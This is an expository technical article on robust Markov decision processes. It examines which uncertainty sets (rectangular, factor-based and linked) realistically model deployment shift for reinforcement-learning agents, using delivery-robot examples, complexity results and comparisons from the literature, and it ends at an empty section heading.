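# Which Uncertainty Sets Realistically Model Deployment Shift for Learned Agents

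## Robust decision processes and deployment shift

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose responses depend partly on chance. A robust MDP covers the case in which nobody knows exactly how the environment responds. The designer specifies a set of possible environments, called the uncertainty set, and computes the behaviour with the best worst-case result across that set. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, use robust MDPs for agents that train in a simulator or on old records and then have to work somewhere else. Any difference between the training environment and the one where the agent is used is a deployment shift. A robust agent's guarantee holds only for environments in the uncertainty set, so the choice of set matters a great deal, but designers have often chosen sets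 that make the computation easier.

### The decision process

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. Its *state* $s$ is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here means its location, its battery charge and whether it holds a parcel. At each step it takes an *action* $a$, such as driving forward, waiting or calling the lift. The *transition kernel* $P$ gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of each next state $s'$ for each state and action. For example, when the robot drives at the lobby ramp, it might reach the upper floor with probability 0.9 and slip back with probability 0.1. Each step also brings a reward $r(s,a,s')$, which is positive for a delivery and slightly negative for a wasted minute.

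A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule by which the robot chooses actions from what it has observed. It may draw on the whole history of the run; a *stationary* policy depends on the current state alone. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, counting from step 0. The usual measure of a policy is its discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and the expectation averages over the runs that the policy and the kernel produce together. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. When the designer knows the kernel, the problem is easy by the standards of the field. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out, some stationary policy with no randomness in it is optimal from every starting state, and standard algorithms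 find it.

In practice, the designer has only a nominal model, a kernel taken from a simulator or estimated from past data. A policy that performs very well in this model can perform poorly in an environment that differs slightly from it.

### A game against nature

The robust approach replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of kernels and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

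This can be read as a two-move game. The designer commits to a policy, then an opponent, conventionally called "nature", sees the policy and picks the kernel in $\mathcal{U}$ that gives it the lowest return. Nature is only a device for describing a minimum, so the formulation does not imply that the real environment is hostile. Grand-Clément points out that the policy may respond to everything that has happened so far, while nature picks one kernel and keeps it for the whole run.

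To illustrate the objective, suppose the ramp is worth 10 if the robot gets up it and 0 if it slips, while the longer route by the goods lift is always worth 6. In the nominal model the robot slips with probability 0.1, so the ramp is worth 9 on average and is the better choice. If the uncertainty set allows slip probabilities from 0.05 to 0.3, the ramp's worst case is an average of 7, and the robust policy still takes it. If the set extends to 0.7, the worst case drops to 3 and the robust policy takes the lift.

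Computation is one reason not to simply use the uncertainty set one believes in. Grand-Clément proves that for a general set, computing even the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating this return is also NP-hard. The standard way to avoid the problem is to use a rectangular set, in which the kernel at each state varies independently of the rest.

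### Where uncertainty sets came from

Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the problem as a game with nature, which is hostile in one version and helpful in another. They also gave a Bayesian version. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, used linear inequalities to define the possible next-state probabilities for each state and action. They thought this form suited both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. The resulting sets of probabilities are polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. They were slow to compute with and, according to the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024), tended to produce excessively cautious policies.

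The modern form dates from 2005, when two independent lines of work were published. In *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report behind one of them, Iyengar (2002) derived the uncertainty set from the confidence region around an estimated kernel, which contains roughly all the kernels that remain plausible given the recorded transitions. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) did much the same in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* and showed that robustness then required almost no extra computation. In Iyengar's timings on random problems with 500 states, a robust solution took somewhat less than twice as long as an ordinary one.

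Both lines of work addressed estimation error. They assume that the world stays fixed and only the estimate is off, so the uncertainty set should shrink as the data grow. In a deployment shift the world itself changes, and more data from before the change may not help. A million recorded trips up a dry ramp are little help in predicting trips up the same ramp in January. The same construction has since been applied to deployment shift. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives the models close to a simulator as its example of an uncertainty set. The mathematics still applies in that setting, but the statistical justification for the set's size and shape does not, because no number of samples from a simulator can be used to measure how far the simulator is from the real building.

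### What deployment can change

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, sort shifts by the point at which they enter the loop between agent and world. Four of their entry points matter most here: the dynamics, the observations, the executed actions and the timing of the control loop. (They also count changes in the reward and in the look or layout of a scene. Changes of look act mainly through the observations.)

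A dynamics shift changes what happens when the agent takes the same action in the same state, for example because the floor is wet, a parcel is heavier than any in training, or a wheel has worn down. This is the only kind of shift that the standard robust MDP represents directly, because it replaces only the transition kernel with an uncertainty set.

Executed actions can differ from commanded ones. The policy outputs $a$, and a weak left motor delivers some other $\tilde{a}$ with probability $A(\tilde{a}\mid s,a)$. A designer can fold this into the kernel, because from the policy's side the world now behaves as

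$$P'(s,a,s')=\sum_{\tilde{a}}A(\tilde{a}\mid s,a)\,P(s,\tilde{a},s').$$

An ordinary uncertainty set can represent an action shift if the designer thought to include it. However, a weak motor alters the transition kernel at every state at once, and many sets do not preserve this dependence between states.

The standard model assumes that the policy receives the true state. If the robot's position estimate is off by one corridor, then in corridor A it takes the action its policy prescribes for corridor B. The harm depends on what that action is, so no fixed table of next states can represent the fault for every policy. Sensor faults therefore require a model of what the agent observes as well as of how the environment changes.

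Changes in timing are awkward to model. If commands take effect three steps late, the next state depends on an action from three steps ago, so the current state and action no longer suffice to predict it. The designer can fix this by adding the last three commands to the state, but with five possible actions, that multiplies the number of states by 125. Chen and colleagues judge that no single component of the MDP represents latency cleanly. A change in the control period, the time between one decision and the next, is easier to model because it amounts to a new transition kernel for a longer or shorter step.

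These events are common on hardware. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) describes a cheap four-legged robot whose motors take 76 milliseconds to reach a commanded position and return readings of roughly zero for joint speed and effort, whatever the leg is doing. Its policy had trained on 60 observation values with no delay. On the real robot, only 15 of the 60 came from sensors, and the engineers had to reconstruct most of the others in software. A perfect simulation of how the legs move would not have closed that gap. Deployment can also differ from training only in timing. In a cart-and-pole experiment in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026), the simulated physics stayed the same while the interval between decisions shrank by up to a factor of 100. One of the two learned controllers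 made good use of the finer control, while the other did best at its training interval.

The focus on dynamics is still reasonable. When Chen and colleagues tested two strong robust methods against mixtures of shifts on two simulated robots, the dynamics component reduced performance most on both. But a result for one kind of shift does not transfer to the others. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classified a selection of robustness studies by what each changed, and found none that altered the observation mechanism or the way the hardware carries out the policy. Benchmarks cover these shifts better. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), for example, disturbs observations, actions and the environment across more than sixty tasks.

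### Two ways to get the set wrong

An uncertainty set can leave out the shift that occurs, and the robust policy's guarantee then no longer applies. In the ramp example, the set allowed slip probabilities up to 0.3, which guaranteed the policy at least 7. On a wet day the robot slips with probability 0.6. The policy still takes the ramp and earns 4, when the lift would have earned 6.

An uncertainty set can also be too large, containing the real shift along with conditions that cannot occur. Suppose the lobby has a good mat and the slip probability never exceeds 0.3. If the robot plans against a set that extends to 0.7, it takes the lift route every day and earns 6. It could have earned 9 on a dry floor and at least 7 on the worst real one. A policy that gives up return to guard against impossible conditions is *conservative* in the bad sense.

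Enlarging an uncertainty set extends the guarantee to more possible deployment environments, but it can make the policy too conservative. If $\mathcal{U}$ lies inside a larger set $\mathcal{V}$, then every policy's worst-case return over $\mathcal{V}$ is no higher than its worst-case return over $\mathcal{U}$. When the larger set includes implausible transition kernels that lower the worst-case return, the robust policy is chosen to defend against them.

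Iyengar measured how much return robust policies give up on random problems with 100 or 200 states in which the only decision is when to stop. With sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policies lost about 15% of their return in the nominal model, while their worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policies. The two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states. Some worst-case advantage was certain in advance, because the worst case was taken over the same set for which the robust policy was optimal. The experiment measures the return lost by protecting against estimation error, but it provides no evidence that a changed environment would lie inside the set.

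*Robust Successor Features* (2026) optimises the expected return over the uncertainty set instead of the worst-case return, which it calls overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. Including unrealistic environments in the set then does less harm, since each counts only in proportion to its weight. However, the designer has to choose the weights, and the objective still ignores any shift outside the set.

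If an uncertainty set grows in every direction and keeps its shape, it can include more real deployment shifts only by also including more impossible ones. A set with a different shape may include more of the real shifts and fewer of the impossible ones.

### Tests of realism

The first test of an uncertainty set is whether it contains the real shift. If the set contains the true kernel, the robust policy earns at least the worst-case return that the designer computed. Grand-Clément shows that, for sets built from random data, this guarantee therefore holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true kernel. Wiesemann and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, fix that probability in advance by building the set as a confidence region. For a deployment shift, designers cannot estimate this probability from the training data, so the evidence has to come from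 what changes when agents leave the simulator.

Two uncertainty sets can both include the wet floor but differ greatly in what else they contain, and those other contents determine how much return the policy loses.

The last test is whether the set lets the agent benefit from learning the shift. A small example from Grand-Clément fits the delivery robot. A parked cart blocks one of two corridors, but the robot does not know which. A round trip takes two steps, and the robot earns a reward of 1 on the second step if the corridor it chose is clear. Suppose the discount factor is, say, 0.9. Under the best stationary policy, the robot tosses a coin before every trip to choose a corridor, which guarantees a return of 2.37. Under a policy with memory, it tosses the coin once, learns from the first trip which corridor is clear, and takes that one from then on. This guarantees 4.29, compared with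 4.74 for a robot that knew the clear corridor from the start.

That gain exists because the cart stays in place. If someone could secretly move it before each trip, memory would be useless and the guarantee would fall back to 2.37. Wibowo and colleagues therefore distinguish what changes from when it changes, which may be between training and deployment, during operation, or both. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui define one game in which nature fixes the kernel once and another in which it may change the kernel at every step. They derive their uncertainty sets from the first game but solve the second, because the first seemed too hard to solve.

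The corridor example also shows how the tests are related. If the uncertainty set treats the outcome of each action separately, as the most common rectangular sets do, it includes a world with a cart in both corridors, which nobody has ever seen in this building. Every policy earns zero in that world, so every policy has a guarantee of zero. The robust objective therefore gives the same value to a robot that learns from its first trip and one that keeps driving into the same cart.

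## The assumption that states shift independently

Most robust MDPs that can be solved at a useful size assume rectangularity. The strictest form of this assumption treats the outcome of each action separately, as in the corridor example. The weaker form requires only that what happens in one state places no restriction on what happens in another. Real shifts seldom behave this way. A heavy parcel is just as heavy at the ramp as in the lift, and rain wets every entrance at once. For some shifts, though, the assumption does no harm.

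### Cartesian products and the mixing test

For a kernel $P$, let $P(s,a)$ be the row of next-state probabilities that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and let $P(s)$ be all the rows at $s$ together, one for each action. An uncertainty set is *s-rectangular* if it is a Cartesian product over states,

$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{U}_s ,$$

where $\mathcal{U}_s$ contains the possible values of $P(s)$. The product means that every combination counts: pick any member of $\mathcal{U}_s$ for each state, and the kernel assembled from these picks belongs to $\mathcal{U}$. The set is *sa-rectangular* if the product runs over state-action pairs, $\mathcal{U}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{U}_{sa}$, so that even the rows for two actions in the same state vary independently. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore s-rectangular too. An ordinary rectangle has the same structure, since the range of $x$ does not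 depend on $y$.

Grand-Clément gives an equivalent definition that is easier to apply. A set is s-rectangular if and only if, for any two kernels in it, the set also contains every kernel that combines the first's rows at some states with the second's rows at the remaining states. The definition of sa-rectangularity is the same, except that rows are combined by state-action pair instead of by state.

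The corridor set contains two kernels, one for each position of the cart, and they differ only at the state where the robot chooses a corridor. Combining them state by state therefore always gives one of the two, so the set is s-rectangular. It is not sa-rectangular, because combining them action by action can pair the blocked row for the first corridor with the blocked row for the second. The resulting kernel describes a building with two carts, which is not in the set. If the cart stood on one of two ramps in different parts of the building, the set would not be s-rectangular either.

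Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, illustrates the same distinction with letters for the unknown probabilities in a transition diagram. An uncertainty set can be s-rectangular if a letter appears on two actions from the same state, but not if it appears at two different states. A single physical unknown such as floor friction usually affects many states, so a set built from it is not s-rectangular. Sets that let each row move within some distance of the nominal row, with a separate limit for each row, are s-rectangular by construction.

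Any uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ that is not s-rectangular can be enlarged into one that is. Its *s-rectangular extension* is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it, and consists of every kernel formed by choosing, independently for each state, any $P(s)$ that occurs in some kernel of $\mathcal{U}$. The extension can be much larger than the original set. If a building has ten ramps that are either all wet or all dry, the original set has two kernels and its extension has 1,024. In the 1,022 added kernels, some ramps are wet and others are dry.

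### The robust Bellman update

Standard planning methods give each state a value $v(s)$, the discounted return from that state onward, and improve these values by looking one step ahead again and again. The robust version does the same with a minimum over the uncertainty set. For a fixed stationary policy $\pi$ that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(s,a)$, the update is

$$(T^{\pi}v)(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

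The planner starts from any values, applies the update at every state and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$, a hundred sweeps reduce it more than 37,000-fold. The values converge to $v^{\pi}$, the only vector that the update leaves unchanged.

The sum inside the minimum involves only $P(s)$, so the minimum can be solved separately for each state. For the lobby ramp, the slip probability can range from 0.05 to 0.3, and the minimum is at 0.3 as long as getting up the ramp is worth more than slipping back. The kernel on the upper floor affects this choice only through the value already assigned to that floor.

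Independence is needed when the planner combines these separate answers. The rows that give the minimum at the lobby and those that give the minimum at the loading bay may come from different kernels. For $v^{\pi}$ to be the policy's return in one of the worlds the designer had in mind, a single kernel in $\mathcal{U}$ must contain all the chosen rows. An s-rectangular set always contains such a kernel because it admits every combination of rows. Nature then faces an ordinary MDP, in which its "action" at $s$ is a choice from $\mathcal{U}_s$ and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Grand-Clément calls this the adversarial MDP, and the standard MDP algorithms apply to it.

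To find the best policy, the planner also maximises over the action probabilities at each state. In an sa-rectangular set, the minimum moves inside the sum over actions and the update becomes

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

The planner finds the worst row for each action and takes the action whose worst row is best, so a deterministic policy is enough. In an s-rectangular set, nature chooses the rows for all the actions in a state together, and randomising can help, as the coin toss did in the corridor example. The optimal probabilities can be irrational. Grand-Clément gives a two-state problem with rewards of 0 and 1 and $\gamma=1/2$ in which the optimal policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$.

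If an s-rectangular set is also closed and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, some stationary policy is optimal among all policies. (The corridor set has only two isolated members, which is why memory could help there.)

A designer can run the update on a set that is not rectangular, and the values still converge. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the result is the policy's worst-case return over the set's s-rectangular extension, not over the set itself. This is because the minimum at $s$ depends only on $P(s)$, and the original set and its extension allow exactly the same choices of $P(s)$. If the minimum is inside the sum over actions, the result is the worst case over the sa-rectangular extension, which is equal or lower.

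The extension contains the original set, so the computed guarantee still holds in every world the designer included. However, the guarantee may be much too low because the extension also contains the spliced worlds.

### Why general sets are hard

The reason to accept those extra worlds is that evaluating a policy over a general set is NP-hard. The proof in Grand-Clément's notes, adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors, shows how links between states cause the difficulty. It starts from a standard NP-hard problem, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a tour of $n$ points joined by one-way roads can visit every point exactly once and return to the start.

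The proof turns the road map into an MDP. The points are the states, there is only one action, and the agent starts at a point $s_0$. It earns 1 at $s_0$ and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only the given roads and for which the probabilities of arriving at each state from all $n$ states add up to 1. This condition links the states, because a kernel that raises the probability of moving to a state from one state must lower it from others.

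Nature minimises the return by keeping the agent away from $s_0$ for as long as possible. The condition on arrivals means that, in the long run, the agent spends equal time at every point on its circuit, so the average gap between visits to $s_0$ is at most $n$ steps. It follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of convex functions, that the return is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

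and that it reaches this bound only if every gap is exactly $n$ steps. A Hamiltonian cycle produces such gaps. In the other direction, every kernel in the set is a mixture of deterministic ones that send each point to a different successor. If every gap is exactly $n$ steps, each of these deterministic kernels must lead the agent through all the other points before it gets back to $s_0$, and that route is a Hamiltonian cycle. Computing the worst-case return therefore settles whether the tour exists. The agent has no decisions to make in this problem, so all of the difficulty lies in evaluating the worst case.

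The rectangular extension removes the difficulty by dropping the condition on arrivals. Take four points with roads in both directions between every pair, and let $\gamma=0.9$. In the original set, the worst kernel sends the agent round all four points, so it earns 1 at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, for a return of about 2.91. In the extension, nature can send the agent from $s_0$ to a second point and then keep it moving between that point and a third forever. The return is then 1, about a third of the true worst case.

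Rectangular problems are much easier, though not always easy. For sa-rectangular sets defined by linear inequalities, Pérez proves that the worst-case return of a fixed deterministic stationary policy can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the discount factor is also fixed, a standard algorithm finds the best policy in polynomial time. When the discount factor is part of the input, deciding whether some policy guarantees a given return is in NP, so a proposed policy can be checked in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for making that decision would also solve parity games, which are two-player games on graphs, and whether such a method exists for them is a long-standing open question. For s-rectangular sets, Pérez shows only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough.

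### Simultaneous solvability

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, in general, a set that links states cannot also work with the Bellman update. Among closed convex sets, only the s-rectangular ones let the update give the true worst-case return for every stationary policy, reward, discount factor and starting distribution. When the minimum sits inside the sum over actions, only the sa-rectangular ones do.

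Their proof uses a property that they call *simultaneous solvability*. Attach an arbitrary price $V(s,a,s')$ to every transition. At each state $s$, some kernels in $\mathcal{U}$ minimise the local cost

$$\sum_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s,a,s').$$

The property holds if, whatever the prices, at least one kernel in $\mathcal{U}$ minimises the local cost at every state at once.

The case $\gamma=0$, where only the first step counts, shows why the update needs this property. Suppose the prices are the rewards, the policy chooses all actions with equal probability, and every starting state is equally likely. The update finds the minimum at each state separately, and its overall result is their average. No kernel in $\mathcal{U}$ can go below the minimum at any state, so a kernel can match this average only by reaching the minimum at every state.

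The property in turn implies that the set is a product. Grand-Clément's notes give a short geometric argument. Suppose a closed convex set $\mathcal{U}$ lacks one of its own splices. Then a hyperplane separates the missing kernel from $\mathcal{U}$. With the hyperplane's coefficients as weights, the missing kernel has a strictly smaller weighted sum than any kernel in $\mathcal{U}$. But simultaneous solvability implies that the minimum weighted sum over $\mathcal{U}$ equals the minimum over its extension, which contains the missing kernel. This contradiction shows that $\mathcal{U}$ contains all its splices.

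The statement requires convexity, though the exception has little practical importance. With two states and one action, a kernel is a pair $(p,q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of moving to the first state from the first and second states respectively. The set containing the four corners $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and the centre $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ fails the mixing test, since it does not contain $(0,\tfrac12)$. The update is still exact, because the centre is never the only minimiser of a linear objective, so adding it changes no worst case.

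The requirement that the update work for *every* reward matters more in practice. If rewards cannot depend on the next state, some sets that build their rows from shared factors also qualify. A designer normally has one task in mind, and a set can satisfy simultaneous solvability for all the values assigned to next states in that task even if it fails for others.

When the states conflict, a policy can sometimes exploit the link between them. In an example from Grand-Clément, two states share an unknown $p$ between 0 and 1, and only the first action counts. In the first state, the better action earns an average reward of $1-p$. In the second, the agent can pass and get 0, or gamble for an average of $2p-1$. If it is sure to start in the second state, it should pass, because $p$ might be 0 and the gamble would then average $-1$. If both starting states are equally likely, always passing in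 the second state guarantees an average of only 0, since $p$ might be 1. Gambling there half the time earns an average of exactly 0.25 whatever $p$ is, because any change in $p$ that lowers the reward in one state raises it by the same amount in the other.

The extension allows $p=1$ in the first state together with $p=0$ in the second. The hedge then fails, and the best guarantee is 0. The example also shows that the right action in the second state can depend on how likely the agent was to start there. Grand-Clément proves that, when there are at least two states and two actions, s-rectangular sets are the only closed convex sets that ensure, for all rewards and discount factors, that a single policy is best for every starting distribution.

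### When the extension changes the decision

Tirinzoni, Chen and colleagues say in *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2018) that assuming the worst independently in every state is often too conservative. They add that most MDPs of practical interest have properties that couple the transitions of several state-action pairs. But only some kinds of coupling make a rectangular set too conservative, as a small example shows.

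Suppose the delivery robot's bold route requires it to climb a ramp (A) and then cross a polished floor (B). It earns an undiscounted reward of 1 only if it completes both. The robot does not know whether its parcel is light or heavy. A heavy parcel makes the climb harder but helps the wheels grip the polished floor.

| World | Success at A | Success at B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
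| Heavy load | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Splice: heavy at A, light at B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Splice: light at A, heavy at B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |

Only the first two worlds can occur, and the bold route succeeds with probability 0.665 in both. The Bellman update starts at B and works backwards. The lowest success probability at B is 0.70, with the light load, so reaching B is worth 0.70. The lowest at A is also 0.70, but with the heavy load, so the update returns $0.70\times0.70=0.49$. This would be the robot's chance of success if the parcel were heavy while the robot carried it up the ramp and became light at the top.

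A cautious route by the goods lift succeeds with probability 0.60 under either load. The robot takes it because the rectangular calculation puts the other route at 0.49, but that route's true success probability is 0.665, whichever parcel the robot has. The robot therefore gives up 0.065 in success probability on every trip to guard against a parcel that changes weight on the way.

Including intermediate loads leaves the true worst case at 0.665. If the success probabilities change linearly with the load, a medium parcel gives 0.825 on each manoeuvre and about 0.68 overall. The decision is wrong only because the cautious route's 0.60 falls between 0.49 and 0.665. If it were 0.45 or 0.70, both calculations would choose the same route. The relative gap between the two worst cases grows with task length. With five climbs and five crossings, the true worst case is about 0.13 and the rectangular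 one is about 0.03.

If a second ramp replaces the polished floor, a heavy load gives 0.70 on both manoeuvres and a light load gives 0.95 on both. The set still fails the mixing test, since no real parcel gives 0.70 on one ramp and 0.95 on the other. But the true worst case is now the heavy load, at $0.70\times0.70=0.49$, and the extension has the same minimum because the two spliced worlds each give 0.665. Both calculations correctly favour the lift in this case.

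The heavy load is now worst at both manoeuvres. The proof by Grand-Clément and colleagues gives the general rule. For a fixed policy, the update converges to a set of values. If one kernel in the original set attains the minimum at every state given those values, then the update has computed that kernel's actual return, which is the true worst case. The rectangular extension always keeps the real shift, and it distorts the worst case only when no single kernel is worst at every state. Even then, a conflict between states that the policy never visits has no effect on its return.

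A designer has to check the rule for each policy. With the same two parcels, a route over two ramps has a single worst load, but a route over a ramp and a polished floor does not. A designer who tested only the first route might wrongly conclude that the rectangular set was harmless for the whole building.

A rectangular set is therefore a good candidate for shifts that make everything harder together, as a weak battery or worn wheels plausibly do, even though they affect many states at once. The assumption causes more problems when a shift makes some states harder and others easier. For example, a wind that slows a robot on the way out may speed it up on the way back, and a cart that blocks one ramp leaves the other clear.

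For shifts of this second kind, shrinking the rectangular set does not solve the problem. Because the set is a product, excluding the parcel that changes weight requires excluding either the 0.70 at A, which also rules out the real heavy load, or the 0.70 at B, which also rules out the real light one.

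## Sets that link states and can still be solved

An uncertainty set has to link the ramp and polished-floor states to rule out a parcel that changes weight between them. Researchers have proposed several linked sets that avoid the NP-hardness of the general case. Each allows only links of a particular form, so a designer has to check whether real shifts take that form.

### Factor models

In a factor model, every row of the kernel is a mixture of the same few probability distributions over next states. Write $w^1,\dots,w^r$ for these distributions, the *factors*, and $u_{sa}(i)$ for the weight of factor $i$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The uncertainty set contains every kernel of the form

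$$P(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^{i},\qquad w^{i}\in\mathcal{W}^{i}.$$

The designer knows the weights, which sum to 1 for each state and action. Nature picks each factor from its own set $\mathcal{W}^i$, independently of the others, which is why the literature calls the set *r-rectangular*. If two rows share a factor, any change to that factor affects both.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) gives medicine as an application, because the same genetics and demographics affect a patient's prospects in every state of health. For the delivery robot, a change in the recovery service would be a suitable shift. Suppose staff carry the robot to either the charging dock or the workshop whenever it gets stuck, and the probability of each is unknown but the same throughout the building. One factor, with its probability split between the dock and the workshop, describes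 this exactly.

The model cannot represent ramps that get wet together. From the foot of ramp A, the robot can only end up at the foot or the top of A, so any factor with positive weight there must put all its probability on those two places. Ramp B has a different foot and top, so the two ramps share no factor, and nature can wet one and leave the other dry. A factor is a distribution over particular next states, not a physical cause such as friction or load. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) adds that real underlying causes are typically not independent and may affect the transitions nonlinearly.

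The attraction of the model is that it is easy to solve. Given current values $v$, the algorithm of Goyal and Grand-Clement first finds the worst version of each factor and then updates every state:

$$\beta_i=\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}^i}\sum_{s'}w(s')\,v(s'),\qquad v(s)\leftarrow\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i}u_{sa}(i)\,\beta_i\Bigr].$$

A sweep takes $r$ minimisations, whereas with an sa-rectangular set it generally takes one for every state-action pair. If linear inequalities define the factor sets, the work per sweep grows roughly as $r$ times the cube of the number of states. There is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. As far as Goyal and Grand-Clement knew, this was the first set with linked states for which anyone could compute an optimal robust policy.

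### Is a factor set less conservative?

Goyal and Grand-Clement tested their model on two small problems. In one, an operator decides whether to repair a machine with eight states of wear and two of repair. In the other, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient with five states of health, plus death. They fitted 12 factors to the 20 rows of the machine's nominal kernel and 8 factors to the patient's 15 uncertain rows. They then let each probability in a factor change by up to $\tau$, and they also limited the factor's total change.

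For comparison, they built an s-rectangular set in which each probability in the nominal kernel could move by up to $\tau$, with a limit on the total movement at each state. They scaled returns so that the nominal policy, the best one for the nominal model, earns 100 in that model. With $\tau=0.09$ they found:

| | Machine, factor set | Machine, s-rectangular set | Patient, factor set | Patient, s-rectangular set |
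|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, worst case | 90.04 | 85.46 | 35.63 | 31.51 |
| Robust policy, worst case in its own set | 90.04 | 86.62 | 36.56 | 38.69 |
| Robust policy in the nominal model | 100.00 | 97.81 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Robust policy, average over 10,000 random kernels | 97.55 | 95.79 | 73.77 | 64.94 |

The random kernels in the last row come from a wider region in which every probability can move independently by up to $\tau$. The factor policies also did better on average when the random changes had a factor structure. Goyal and Grand-Clement concluded that the factor set is the less conservative model.

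A later theorem seems to contradict them. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that if rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over a factor set as over that set's own sa-rectangular extension. The reason is visible in the algorithm. For any values $v$,

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')=\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\,\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}^i}\sum_{s'}w(s')\,v(s').$$

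The minimum on the right does not depend on $s$ or $a$, so one choice of factors is worst for every row at once. The kernel built from those factors belongs to the factor set. The extension contains many more kernels, but none of them gives the policy a lower return.

Rewards in both experiments depend only on the state and the action, so the theorem applies to them. The worst cases would have been identical if Goyal and Grand-Clement had compared the factor set with its own rectangular extension. They compared it with a separately built s-rectangular set, so their results are compatible with the theorem. The guarantees they report for the patient problem show that this set does not contain the factor set. The best guarantee is 38.69 over the s-rectangular set and 36.56 over the factor set, and enlarging a set can never raise the best guarantee.

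Different limits on total movement are one likely cause of the gap in the first row of the table. The nominal policy takes a single action in each state, so only one row per state matters to it. In the factor set, with $S$ states, that row can move by at most $\sqrt{S}\,\tau$ in total. In the s-rectangular set, nature has a total of $\sqrt{SA}\,\tau$ for all $A$ actions at a state and can apply all of it to the one row that the policy uses. That row can therefore move up to 1.4 times as far for the machine and 1.7 times as far for the patient. The links between states contribute nothing to the worst case, so the gap must come from differences of this kind.

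The averages over random kernels also add little support to the argument for linked states. In the machine problem, the robust policy for the factor set was always identical to the nominal policy, so the comparison shows only that a policy optimised for the nominal model does well near that model, as one would expect.

Grand-Clément and colleagues extend the equivalence to sets in which the weights also vary, independently from state to state, and to sets in which some states share factors while others vary on their own. A factor model can still describe a set compactly and make it faster to solve, but under this condition on rewards, the resulting policy is no less conservative than the one from the model's rectangular extension. Grand-Clément also shows that, under the same condition, no policy with memory can guarantee more than the best stationary policy, so the agent gains nothing under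 the robust objective by learning which factors it faces.

### When rewards depend on the next state

The condition on rewards is often easy to meet. If the robot gets a reward for arriving at an office, the designer can instead give that reward one step later, for being there, and adjust it for the discount. This does not work directly when the reward depends on both the state the robot left and the state it reached.

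In that case, the equivalence can fail and the problem becomes hard. Grand-Clément proves that computing a fixed policy's worst-case return is NP-hard even with a single factor, and credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. The proof uses the clique problem, which can be stated as finding the largest group of guests at a party who all know one another. The guests are the states, and nature chooses one distribution from which every next guest is drawn, regardless of the current guest. The agent earns 1 if two consecutive guests are strangers or the same person, and 0 otherwise. Nature minimizes the agent's average reward by spreading the probability evenly over a largest group of mutual acquaintances. If that group has $m$ members, the same guest comes up twice in a row with probability $1/m$, so the worst-case average reward per step is $1/m$, and computing it also gives $m$.

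Learning can also improve the guarantee here. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and at every step the next state is state 1 with the same unknown probability $p$. The agent in effect bets on whether the state will change. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best stationary policy guarantees $-3.33$. The agent can guarantee $-2.66$ by recording which state the first step led to and, from the third decision onward, betting that this state is the more likely one.

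### Limits on how often nature may deviate

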